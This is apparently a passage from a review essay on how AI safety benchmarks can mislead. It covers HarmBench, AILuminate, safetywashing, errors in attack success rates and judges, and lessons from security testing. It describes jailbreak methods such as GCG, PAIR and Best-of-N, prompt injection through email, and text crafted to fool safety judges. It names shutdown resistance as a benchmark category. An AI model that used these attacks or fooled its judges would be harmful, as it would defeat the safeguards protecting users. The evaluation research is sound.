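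Sandboxes may have the opposite bias. Li, Fung and colleagues find that more realistic benchmarks report higher rates of unsafe behavior than less realistic ones testing similar risks. The benchmarks also use different tasks, so realism may not fully explain the gap. In the live benchmark, WASP, attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but agents often lacked the skill to finish the attacker's task. WASP's creators call this "security by incompetence", and this protection would disappear as agents improved.

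The benchmarks also differ in where the danger comes from. Thirteen place hostile content in the agent's surroundings, nine involve several agents, eight give the agent an incentive to break a rule, six test the agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown, and four have a user ask for something harmful. The prompt injection benchmarks are the most alike in method. Most run in a sandbox with a limited set of tools and check for one forbidden action. One would expect this if designers favored threats that a program can score, although prompt injection is also a serious threat.

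Twenty-four of the 40 benchmarks measure only unsafe behavior. An agent that refused every request would get a perfect score on these, and so might one that couldn't use its tools.

Li, Fung and colleagues tested whether the choice of benchmark matters by running twelve models on four benchmarks. They measured agreement between the resulting model rankings with Kendall's *W*, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. *W* was 0.10, with a *p*-value of 0.94, meaning that unrelated rankings would show at least this much agreement 94% of the time. For these twelve models, a good result on one benchmark was little help in predicting results on the others. This doesn't show that any of the benchmarks is wrong, because the four cover three different risks.

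The classification itself has weaknesses. The first author initially decided which risks each benchmark covered, and three language models then checked those decisions for mistakes. The models suggested no change to 99.1% of the entries, but according to the paper, this figure probably overstates reliability because the models were given the existing answers.

### How HarmBench and AILuminate are built

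*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) set out to make jailbreak results comparable. It found at least nine different test setups in earlier papers. Changing only the maximum reply length could change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30%, at least under the simple text-matching rules that earlier work used to detect success.

HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviors that an attacker might want from a model. Of these, 200 are ordinary text requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of context and 110 come with an image. HarmBench reserves 100 behaviors for development and 410 for testing, and forbids attackers and defenders to tune their methods on the test set.

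The evaluation has three steps. An attack method *g* writes test prompts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ for a behavior *y*. The target model *f* then answers each prompt with up to *T* = 512 tokens. Finally, a classifier *c* returns 1 if the answer shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average:

ASR(*y*, *g*, *f*) = (1/*N*) Σ *c*(*f*_T(*x*ᵢ), *y*)

For most behaviors, *c* is a language model trained for this task. For copyright, a program compares the answer with the protected text by hashing, which turns passages into short codes that are quick to match.

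The formula scores a single answer to each prompt, so it can't score a conversation. Mazeika and colleagues also use greedy decoding, in which the target model always chooses its most likely next token, and say they do this for efficiency. The scale of the project helps explain these choices. They compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defenses. Running every method on every model and defense for all 400 text behaviors would take 237,600 combinations. At the $40 per human session assumed earlier, one session for each would cost about $9.5 million. They give a similar reason for automating, arguing that manual red teaming scales poorly and can't cover the full range of attacks.

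An attack can adapt to its target even when the benchmark scores only a single turn. One of HarmBench's methods, PAIR, has a second language model read the target's replies and rewrite the prompt until it works. HarmBench fixes the attacker's goals but leaves the wording open, so it can be a demanding test when the attacker searches for new prompts against each target. Its basic design seems to have stayed the same since 2024. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes it with the same four groups of behaviors.

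MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs standard tests of computing systems, designed AILuminate to grade products. Version 1.0 launched in December 2024 with twelve categories of hazard, according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). A group of language models tuned for the task evaluates the answers, and MLCommons publishes grades for each system, overall and by hazard.

That benchmark mainly shows how a system responds to harmful requests without a jailbreak. MLCommons has since added a jailbreak benchmark, which grades a system's safety without jailbreaks, then applies them and measures the drop in performance, called the Resilience Gap. MLCommons reports that all 39 models tested did worse under attack than they did ordinarily. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which covers text prompts, no system earned the top grade, "Excellent", and three earned "Very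 Good", which means somewhat better than a reference system.

Single-turn prompts suit this kind of comparison. The tester can send the same request with and without an attack and attribute any difference in the responses to the attack. In a conversation, a sensible attacker would adapt to each system's first answer, so two systems would soon receive different prompts. A fixed list is also easy to keep secret. MLCommons doesn't publish its attack prompts, because criminals could use them.

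MLCommons acknowledges that version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark covers only single-turn exchanges in English, and warns that its automated evaluators make too many errors for high-stakes decisions. It planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, but in June its website still listed the benchmark as a 0.5 draft. A separate MLCommons group is working on a standard for agents, according to the organization's *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

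### Safety scores that follow capability

A benchmark can also overstate progress on safety by measuring something else. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean presenting improvements in general ability as improvements in safety. To test for this, they combined the scores of 26 chat models on twelve knowledge and reasoning benchmarks into one capabilities score. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark scores. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher safety score was always better.

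| Robustness test | What it contains | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Reasoning questions chosen because they fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos, paraphrases and other changes | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar tasks with stronger word changes | 45.8% |
| GCG | Jailbreaks with an optimized string of characters | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Templates collected from the internet | −31.4% |
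| TAP | Jailbreaks written by another language model | −42.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. A developer could therefore raise its ANLI or AdvGLUE score by training a bigger model, without working on robustness. The altered wording in AdvGLUE seems to matter little, since the original tasks correlated with capability at 61.7%.

Ren and colleagues conclude that static robustness tests are more open to safetywashing than dynamic attacks. Their image results support this. Accuracy on a fixed set of difficult photographs had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy, while for robustness to an attack computed for each model the correlation was −41.8%. The language results are harder to interpret this way, because the three jailbreak sets were also static: they came from HarmBench and had not been optimized for each model tested. The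 two halves of the table differ in the task they set. In ANLI and AdvGLUE, a model has to answer a question correctly, so any lack of ability counts as a lack of robustness. In a jailbreak test, it has to avoid giving a harmful answer, and a weak model may pass because it is unable to write one.

The negative correlations are also uncertain. With 26 models, a correlation has to be above about 39% or below about -39% to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and only TAP's does. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have changed their safety training since. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. For example, a test could be independent of capability and still use weak attacks.

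Developers may misuse a benchmark despite warnings from its designers. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions whose answers are stated in the text, for comparison with the ambiguous questions that test for bias. Scores on the questions with stated answers have a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind and other developers have reported these scores as a measure of safety.

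### From prompt to percentage

Even when a benchmark measures the right thing, turning a list of prompts into an attack success rate (ASR) involves many small decisions. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) examine the dataset, the attack, the model's reply and the judge, and find errors that push the ASR both up and down.

Most jailbreak datasets contain 100 to 500 prompts, and researchers often use only some of them. Beyer and colleagues found papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. If 75 of 150 prompts succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, so a test of that size can distinguish two defenses only if they differ considerably. This noise can make a system look better or worse than it is. Ambiguous prompts can also overstate danger. For example, AdvBench, a popular dataset, includes questions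 about drugs that are illegal only in some countries, and a model that answers one as its developer intended may be counted as broken.

The prompts are also mostly short, in English and single-turn. Beyer and colleagues would like datasets of longer conversations, but note that it is hard to make these fair to all models. A stored conversation has to include the model's earlier replies, which come from a particular model.

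Small software details can change how strong an attack is. In one experiment, mishandling a single whitespace token reduced GCG's success rate against a Llama 2 model by 28%. Against a newer Llama model, several reasonable setups of the same attack succeeded 71% to 85% of the time. The rate was 47% when the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, was left out. Such bugs make a model look safer than it is, and they rarely produce an error message. Beyer and colleagues also found a bug that can make models look less safe: widely used attack software, including HarmBench's, often failed to filter out special tokens, so it could count attacks that no real user could send.

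Many attacks search for a prompt that makes the model begin its answer with a set phrase, such as "Sure, here". A model that would naturally begin differently is harder to attack this way, so it looks more robust than it is. Defenses can also benefit from attacks' reliance on set phrases. Mazeika and colleagues trained a defense called R2D2 against GCG, and it resisted other attacks that aimed for the same phrases fairly well, but it remained vulnerable to PAIR, which doesn't depend on them.

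Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word, is convenient because it gives the same answer every time. But deployed chatbots normally choose at random among likely words. A model whose most likely answer is a refusal may still produce a harmful one in some fraction of conversations, so testing only the most likely answer tends to overstate safety.

Sampling many replies can make a safe model look unsafe if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 5,000. An attack that tries 10,000 times then has about an 86% chance of at least one false alarm, which the benchmark would record as a success. For this reason, Beyer and colleagues want papers to separate attacks that get many tries from those that get one, and to check apparent successes by hand.

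The paper also compares two popular judges on more than five million replies. The resulting success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models. The paper recommends reporting results from more than one judge and having a person check about 100 examples for every new attack or defense.

Beyer and colleagues also present the opposing case. Small datasets let researchers with little money test ideas quickly, and fifty prompts are enough to detect a large effect. Automated judges may be imperfect, but nothing else is practical at this scale. Research on image generation progressed rapidly with widely criticized metrics. These arguments are stronger for attacks than for defenses. An attack that succeeds on 48 of 50 prompts clearly works, but if a defense blocks all 50, the attack's true success rate could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence.

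### How often automated judges are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), accepted at the machine learning conference ICML, compared automated judges with human labelers. The researchers took 100 behaviors from HarmBench and ran five kinds of attack on four open models. They labeled 2,370 of the replies themselves and hired people to label 4,272 more. The labelers rated each reply from 1, an explicit refusal, to 5, full compliance, and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labelers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless decisions.

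They then compared four judges with these labels on 2,746 replies. People had rated half of the replies harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For plain requests, HarmBench's own judge was right about 45% of a Llama model's replies and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem, because they often misjudged the same replies.

These results cover mostly difficult replies, so they don't mean that automated judges are right only half the time in ordinary use. Before people labeled the replies, another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had selected those it scored as harmful, which removed most of the easy cases, such as plain refusals. If 9,000 of 10,000 replies are obvious refusals that a judge always classifies correctly, and it is right on half of the rest, its overall accuracy is 95%. A judge can therefore agree closely with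 people in earlier studies and still perform near chance in this one. The difficult replies matter most for an ASR, however, because almost all the recorded successes come from them.

The labels also show how often StrongREJECT was wrong to flag a reply. The paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless replies, but the percentages beside these counts are swapped. If the counts are right, people considered 78% of the flagged replies harmless. The paper's remark that low ratings were more common than high ones supports the counts. The labelers were not especially lenient. They counted partial compliance as harmful, as well as dangerous instructions that wouldn't work, as long as the model had tried to comply.

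Best-of-N makes small random changes to a prompt and samples up to 10,000 replies. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported ASR, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. In cases like this, the benchmark overstated the danger. *A Coin Flip for Safety* concludes that the reported success of many attacks is partly due to the judge's mistakes.

The correction multiplies the reported ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. If the reported ASR is 80% and a quarter of the flags are right, the corrected rate is 20%. The true rate may be higher, because the correction removes the false alarms that overstate danger but doesn't add back the successes the judge missed. In the earlier formula for judge error, it leaves TPR · α, the successes that the judge caught. If the judge caught only 80% of real successes, the true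 rate would be 25%, and the corrected rate would still overstate safety.

The study didn't measure how large that second error is. Nobody labeled the replies that StrongREJECT had passed as safe, because most would have been obvious refusals and the researchers considered labeling them too expensive. Missed successes matter more for robustness claims, which depend on the replies that a judge has passed. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 10,000 replies, all correctly, and 1% of the other 9,900 are also harmful. The reported rate is 1%, but the true rate is almost 2%. A person who checked 300 of the passed replies at random would expect to find about three harmful ones, so a developer could afford a rough check, though perhaps not for a study covering many models and attacks.

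*A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work in which text optimized to fool judges made them classify every harmful output as safe. Ordinary jailbreaks don't try to fool a judge, but an attacker would have a reason to if a product filtered its replies with a similar model.

The judges' accuracy also varied with the type of harm, and the paper suggests that evaluations may favor harms that are easy to recognize. One of its remedies, ReliableBench, could add to this bias because it keeps only the 41 behaviors on which the judges did best. This raises their average accuracy from the mid-50s to 70%. Scores on the smaller set should be more trustworthy, but they don't cover the behaviors that the researchers removed.

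### What benchmark developers use themselves

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry at the time. The industry participants said their safety evaluations didn't use published benchmarks. They relied on internal red teaming, user feedback, and records of what users do, and they kept changing their tests as they learned more.

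The participants wanted benchmarks to measure progress, compare companies and hold developers to account, but several didn't know whether anyone used theirs. One had published a benchmark, presented it at a conference and heard little about who had adopted it. He had planned to keep improving it but lost the incentive. Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark. He thought a prompt stops being a valid test once it is public, because developers will train on it, so he gave each dataset an estimated expiration date. The others cited the cost of updating or the lack of reward for it.

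This fits the argument that researchers get credit for publishing a benchmark but little for the work that would keep it useful. One participant saw many safety benchmarks as part of companies' public relations. Another worried that the benchmarks give developers a false sense of safety.

Five interviews are too few to show how common these views are. Li, Tang and colleagues recruited mainly through their own contacts and social media, and participants may have described their work flatteringly. They worked on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity rather than jailbreaks, and most questions were about how benchmarks go out of date. Nobody asked them directly why they had chosen a static or single-turn test. Still, if other companies work as these participants described, counting published benchmarks is a poor way to learn what developers test in private, and outsiders can rarely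 inspect those tests.

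## Earlier cases from computer security

Outsiders can rarely compare an AI developer's automated tests with stronger ones. Computer security researchers have made similar comparisons in their own field several times, because they could plant flaws themselves, hire professional attackers or collect real network traffic. In four cases, they found what a widely used automated test had missed, or how its results could mislead.

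### Web vulnerability scanners

A web vulnerability scanner is a program that visits a website's pages, submits test inputs to the forms it finds and checks the responses for signs of a security flaw. By 2010, several standards, most notably the payment card industry's, required companies to use scanners. In *State of the Art*, a set of slides on these tools, Bau lists scanning as an accepted way to comply with that standard and asks whether it is also cheaper and less disruptive than other methods.

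Doupé, Cova and Vigna built a photo-sharing site with 16 flaws for *Why Johnny Can't Pentest* (2010) and ran eleven scanners on it. Some were free, and others cost tens of thousands of dollars. No scanner found more than six flaws, and all eleven together found eight. A group of students with average security skills found 15.

Some scanners failed because they never got far enough into the site. One flaw was in the page for uploading pictures, but no scanner could upload a picture until a person demonstrated how, and even then only two succeeded. Other scanners carried out an attack but didn't detect that it had worked. One guessed the administrator's weak password and logged in, and another planted a working attack in a photo comment, but neither reported a flaw.

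The remaining failures had more to do with the site's purpose. A customer could apply the same coupon repeatedly until an order cost nothing. Each request looked normal, so a scanner could detect the problem only if it had some way to determine that customers were supposed to pay. The students found this flaw, but they missed a similar one that let anyone with the right link download a photo without buying it.

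Doupé and colleagues chose the flaws by hand, so the scanners' 50% miss rate doesn't apply to websites in general. The scanners also raised false alarms. One raised more than 200 in every configuration and missed ten of the 16 real flaws. The researchers released their site so that others could test scanners against a known number of flaws. They also cautioned that using a scanner well takes a sophisticated understanding of both the website and the scanner's limits.

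### Password guessing

Websites usually store passwords in scrambled form. An attacker who steals the password file can scramble one guess after another and look for matches. To measure how strong passwords are, researchers run or simulate a cracking program and count the guesses it needs. In *Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability*, Ur, Segreti and colleagues (2015) examined how well these counts predict what a skilled attacker could do. They compared the results of four automated methods with those of KoreLogic, a professional password-recovery company.

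One of the test sets contained 3,000 passwords of at least eight characters, each with lowercase and uppercase letters, digits and symbols. Hashcat, a popular password-cracking program, applies rules to a list of words, such as adding digits or replacing letters with symbols.

| Attack | Share of the 3,000 passwords guessed |
|---|---|
| Hashcat with its default rules | about 2% |
| Hashcat with an experienced user's rules | 30% |
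| Four well-configured automated methods combined | over 40% |
| Professionals | 44% |

The professionals made up to ten times as many guesses as the combined automated methods, so the gap between the last two rows might have been wider with equal numbers of guesses. The gap between the first two rows comes entirely from the rules. Many researchers had used cracking programs with default settings. Doing so here would have led them to conclude that 98% of these passwords resist attack, a weak-attack error of about 42 percentage points compared with the professionals.

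The professionals' advantage came partly from adapting. After ten trillion guesses, an analyst studied the passwords already cracked and wrote new rules, and the success rate jumped. The automated methods had no such feedback, but they often did better early on, and on one set of longer passwords they stayed ahead of the professionals until past ten trillion guesses.

Ur and colleagues also checked whether a single automated method is good enough for comparisons. When they compared whole sets of passwords, such as those created under different length requirements, every well-configured method led to similar conclusions. But the methods often gave different results for individual passwords. One program guessed "P@ssw0rd!" on its 801st try, while another never guessed it. A test can therefore rank large groups correctly and still be badly wrong about a particular item.

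As a remedy, Ur and colleagues set up an automated online service that runs several well-configured guessing methods on passwords that other researchers submit. More than 30 universities were using it by 2017, according to USENIX (2017), the computing association that had published the study. The service gave researchers who couldn't afford to hire professionals a reasonable approximation of the results professionals would get.

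### Intrusion detection

An intrusion detection system monitors a computer network and raises an alarm when it detects signs of an attack. Testing one requires recordings of both attacks and normal traffic. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran the first large comparisons of such systems for DARPA, the US military's research agency.

In *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, Lippmann, Fried and colleagues say they used artificial traffic in 1998 because real traffic contains private emails and passwords, and removing them would have meant examining every message. Attacking a working network could also have damaged it. The team instead wrote software that imitated hundreds of users at a small Air Force base, and launched more than 300 attacks of 38 automated types. At ten false alarms a day, the best detectors caught 63% to 93% of the attacks whose types their developers had seen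 in the training data. They missed about half of the new attacks in two important categories, so the artificial test did expose a serious weakness.

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh questioned whether the other numbers meant much. False alarms come from normal traffic, so the detection rate at ten false alarms a day depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. McHugh found no evidence that the evaluators had checked this. Real networks carry many malformed and unexplained messages, which the simulation apparently left out. The simulated base, with hundreds of workstations, seemed to produce a few tens of kilobits per second, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged 500 kilobits per second. Three machines were the targets of 85 of the test attacks, so a developer could have reduced false alarms by ignoring the rest of the network, though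 McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing so.

McHugh acknowledged that these problems might not have affected the results. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, showed that the problems could affect them. They wrote a detector that they believed could not possibly work. It examined one byte of each request to open a connection and raised an alarm if that byte's value had not appeared in the training data. The best version, which examined part of the sender's address, caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the 1999 evaluation had caught between 40% and 55%.

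Mahoney and Chan then mixed in real traffic from a university server, and the same detector caught nothing. The simulated training traffic contained only 29 outside addresses, compared with 24,924 in the real traffic. An unfamiliar address usually meant an attack in the simulation, but a public web server constantly gets new visitors. The real traffic came from one university, so other networks might give different results. Still, the experiment shows that a useless detector could have scored well in the original evaluation.

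Researchers kept using the data anyway. The 1998 recordings became the basis of KDD99, a machine learning competition dataset in which more than 75% of the records are redundant. *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues, 2009) described the 1999 data as widely used despite its known artifacts. *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (2024) cites a survey of 39 studies from 2017 to 2020, 66% of which used KDD99 or a cleaned-up version of it.

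A lack of alternatives doesn't fully explain this, because Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, catalogued 89 public datasets and argue that researchers are largely unaware of many of them. They also describe a problem that AI benchmarks share. Fair comparisons need fixed data, but fixed data becomes less realistic as networks and attacks change. Only a fraction of network monitoring teams relied on machine learning detectors in the early 2020s, and Goldschmidt and Chudá consider unrealistic test data a major obstacle to adoption.

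Practice changed slowly. Mell, Hu and colleagues, in *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, acknowledged that there was no comprehensive and scientifically rigorous way to test these systems. Three of them had worked on the 1998 evaluation. Other groups have since published many new datasets. Bönninghausen and Uetz (2024), in *Introducing a Comprehensive, Continuous, and Collaborative Survey of Intrusion Detection Datasets*, present a public website that documents the datasets' limitations and is updated as people find new flaws.

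### Fuzzing

Fuzzing tests software automatically by running it on large numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed. The program that generates the inputs, called a fuzzer, usually checks for crashes, which often indicate bugs that an attacker could exploit. Fuzzing has found many serious bugs in real software.

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) examined how researchers show that a new fuzzer is better than an old one, and found problems with the experiments in all 32 papers they assessed. Their own extensive experiments with an existing fuzzer showed that these problems can lead to wrong or misleading conclusions.

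This can happen by chance, because fuzzers make random choices. Suppose two equally good fuzzers each have a 50% chance of finding a certain bug in a day. If a researcher runs each of them once, there is a 50% chance that exactly one will find the bug and appear better. Running each one many times would show that they are equal.

When a fuzzer finds a bug, the bug is real even if the fuzzer's inventors compared their tool badly with others. Claiming that the fuzzer is the best, or that software is safe because the fuzzer found nothing, requires much more evidence. Klees and colleagues ended with guidelines for better experiments, but these didn't settle how to evaluate fuzzers prudently, and *SoK* (2024) took up the question again six years later.

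### When automation beats people

Password guessing and fuzzing suit automation because a program can easily generate new attempts and detect when one succeeds. It can check whether a guess matches the stored password, and a crash is usually obvious. A fast program can therefore try trillions of possibilities in the time a person takes to try a few.

The coupon flaw is different because a tester has to understand what a shop is for to recognize it. Intrusion detection has a similar difficulty. McHugh points out that someone who checks which services a computer offers may be preparing an attack or just trying to connect, and the messages can look the same.

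These conditions make good automated testing possible but don't guarantee it. Hashcat could check every password guess perfectly, but with its default rules it missed most weak passwords. In the DARPA evaluations, a program could score every alarm exactly because the evaluators had launched the attacks themselves. The scores were still misleading because the normal traffic was too easy to distinguish from the attacks.

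As of 2026, AI models can find and exploit software flaws that once required an expert, so programs can now get past some of the obstacles that defeated the scanners in 2010. An AI agent can create an account, upload a picture and work out that a coupon should apply only once. Tasks that depend on understanding a system's purpose therefore no longer reliably require a person.

Whether a program can check its own success still matters. An agent that tries to read a forbidden file can tell immediately whether it worked, and can try again if it didn't. An agent that manages to use a coupon twice has to infer whether the shop's owner intended to allow that, as some may. If it wrongly reports a flaw, a person has to deal with the false alarm. AI agents will therefore probably be most dependable on flaws with a clear sign of success, as earlier tools were, but cover far more of them.

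Attackers benefit from the same progress. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) noted in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that real attackers were already using AI to help with or automate parts of their attacks. An evaluator who left out a threat because only an expert could carry it out may need to reconsider once the attack becomes easy to automate.

### Who tests what in computer security

Security teams commonly combine several kinds of tests because they don't expect one kind to cover everything. When a test finds no problems, what they can conclude depends on the kind of test.

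| Method | How it works | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | A program looks for known types of flaws | On this date, these checks found nothing in the parts of the system that the program reached |
| Penetration testing | Skilled testers look for ways to break in, within agreed limits | These testers did not succeed with the time and access they had |
| Adversary emulation | A red team copies the goals and methods of a particular attacker | The organization stopped or detected these methods |
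| Bug bounty | The organization pays outsiders who report flaws | Nobody has reported another flaw for the rewards on offer |

Security teams usually scan first. Sinha and colleagues explain that teams use tools to deal with the easiest flaws before looking for complicated ones, because attackers also try the easy ones first. This leaves expensive experts more time for problems like the coupon flaw. A company that stops after the scan has checked for common mistakes but hasn't shown that a skilled attacker would fail.

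Penetration tests and adversary emulation can both involve skilled people, but they differ in the methods the team may use. A penetration tester may use any method the agreement allows. An adversary emulation team limits itself to what a particular criminal group or government would probably do, often using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Emulation can also show whether the organization's staff notice an intrusion and respond well, but it provides little evidence of how the organization would fare against attackers who work differently.

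Bug bounties bring in people with ideas that the organization and its consultants may not have thought of. But the organization rarely knows how many people looked or how hard they tried. If nobody reports a flaw, the system may be secure, or the reward may be too small to attract good researchers.

By this standard, a low attack success rate on a fixed list of jailbreak prompts is most like a clean scan. Testing against such a list is a reasonable first check, and the result supports a claim about how the model handled those prompts on that date. A developer that wants to claim a model resists determined attackers needs something closer to a penetration test, in which attackers can study the model and adapt.

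### Threat modeling for AI red teams

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming should become a specialty within cyber red teaming, the older practice of simulating attacks on an organization's computer systems. They draw on a review of 69 papers about cyber red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the AI papers described agreeing on terms beforehand, scanning, analyzing vulnerabilities or attacking the ordinary software around a model, and no cyber paper described an attack on an AI component.

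One of their main recommendations is structured threat modeling. A team first identifies the likely attackers and writes down their goals, resources and usual methods. It then estimates the likelihood and harm of each attack and spends most of its time on the greatest risks. The team updates these profiles as it learns more about real attacks.

For example, suppose a company's AI assistant reads employees' email. Someone who wants the company's customer list might plant instructions in an email, steal an employee's password, or find a database that the company forgot to protect. A prompt injection benchmark tests only the first of these. If the database is open, a very low attack success rate on the benchmark is almost no evidence that the list is safe.

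Threat modeling can also show that a test overstates danger. Sinha and colleagues repeat the criticism that jailbreak researchers often ignore whether an attacker could get the same information from a web search. They also criticize researchers for pursuing small increases in the attack success rate without asking what harm would follow.

They also propose that AI red teams and developers agree on rules of engagement before testing. These define the scope, the attacker to imitate, legal protection for the testers and what happens to the findings. The rules prevent accidents and let later readers see what a result covers. Disclosure matters too, because a flaw in one company's model may exist in another's. In one case, researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its model. OpenAI fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

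Opponents believe AI systems are too different from ordinary software. They favor separate disclosure centers and bug bounties for AI, and worry that cybersecurity's procedures would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care whether a weakness is in the model or in the surrounding software. They add that safe components can form an unsafe system, and that proper controls can secure a system with some insecure components.

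This reply is convincing for products such as the email assistant, where the attacker wants something from the system as a whole. It is weaker when someone runs an openly available model at home to get dangerous instructions, because there may be no surrounding software to test. Sinha and colleagues also don't compare AI red teams that use structured threat modeling with teams that don't, so it is unclear how much this would improve results.

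Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, likewise want AI red teams to learn from cybersecurity and to look beyond the model. But they understand red teaming more broadly than Sinha and colleagues, who define it by the imitation of an adversary. Majumdar and colleagues consider it a way for an organization to question its own assumptions, starting with whether a problem needs AI at all. They think developers can automate much of the testing now called red teaming, but that testing a finished product comes too late for many of the most important questions.

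### How far the comparison with AI holds

Ordinary software usually has a clearer specification than a language model does. If the owner of a photo site says a coupon can be used only once, everyone can agree that using it twice is a flaw. There is no agreed definition of harmful text, so the password study is a better guide to prompt injection tests that check for a specific action than to most jailbreak tests.

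Intrusion detection may be the closest parallel to jailbreak benchmarks. Goldschmidt and Chudá note that even experts can struggle to tell whether traffic is malicious, and that something suspicious on one network may be normal on another. Researchers in that field also kept comparing systems on fixed datasets long after others had published the datasets' flaws. The one-byte detector suggests testing AI benchmarks with a defense that obviously shouldn't work. If that defense scores well, the benchmark is probably measuring something else.

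Developers can also patch most software flaws, often with a small change to the code, and then use a scanner to confirm the fix. Sinha and colleagues point out that many well-known weaknesses of AI models, such as image classifiers' vulnerability to altered images, have no such fix. Passing a test made of old attacks is therefore weaker evidence of security for a language model than for a program whose developer has corrected the faulty code.

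Some ordinary technology has the same problem. Spectre is a class of flaws in modern processors that has no general fix, and the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks is insecure but too widespread to replace. The industry blocks particular attacks where it can, makes others harder to carry out and adds layers of protection. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI, along with designs that don't depend on the model being perfectly secure. An organization that follows this advice can make claims about the whole system even if an attacker can still manipulate the model. For example, it can claim that the assistant cannot send money without a person's approval.

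The four cases are also well known partly because something went wrong. They show how an automated test can mislead, but not how often. To estimate what share of AI robustness claims is too optimistic, researchers have to attack published defenses again.

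## Image classifiers: defenses re-tested with stronger attacks

Researchers have been re-testing published defenses of image classifiers since at least 2017. Most of these defenses are meant to stop an attacker from changing a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The rules for what counts as a successful attack are precise enough that re-testers can check the original claim rather than a similar one.

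### The standard problem

To a classifier, a picture is a list *x* of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each color value of each pixel. The correct label is *y*. The attacker adds a list of changes, δ, and an *l*ₚ norm measures how large the changes are:

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|^*p*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. As *p* grows, the largest change counts for more, and the *l*∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. Researchers also use an *l*₀ measure, which counts how many values changed. A common limit for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of objects, is an *l*∞ norm of ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. Each color value can then move by up to 8 of its 255 steps, which people will rarely notice.

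Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, write the attacker's problem as

δ_adv = arg max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*)

*L* is the loss, a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse, and "arg max" means the δ that makes the loss largest. The usual measure of robustness is then

E[ 1( *f*(*x* + δ_adv) ≠ *y* ) ]

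Here *f* gives the classifier's label for a picture, 1(·) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over pictures and labels drawn from the data. Researchers call this quantity "adversarial robustness", although it is an error rate, so higher is worse. Papers usually report *robust accuracy*, the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

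Gradients make this attack cheap. With one pass forward through the network and one pass back, a program can calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in every color value. The most popular attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats this step:

*x*⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = *P*( *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇*L*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾, *y*)) )

The sign of the gradient ∇*L* shows whether to raise or lower each value, η is the step size, and *P* trims any change that exceeds the limit. A hundred steps are often enough. Scoring is easy too, because a program only has to compare two labels. Researchers can also use the same pictures and the same ε, so results from different papers look comparable.

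PGD calculates new changes to the image for every model, so it is a more demanding test than a stored prompt. But it is still a standard procedure, and a defense can interfere with it without making the classifier harder to fool.

### Who needs an invisible change?

According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who proposed the norm limit as a measure chose it partly because it was a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and they hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. This account is first-hand, since Ian Goodfellow worked on both the original proposal and the Gilmer paper. By 2018, well over fifty defense papers had adopted essentially the same rules, and many of them cited security as their motive.

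Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need a change that nobody could see. They found no compelling example. They sorted attackers by what they are able to submit:

| Constraint | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
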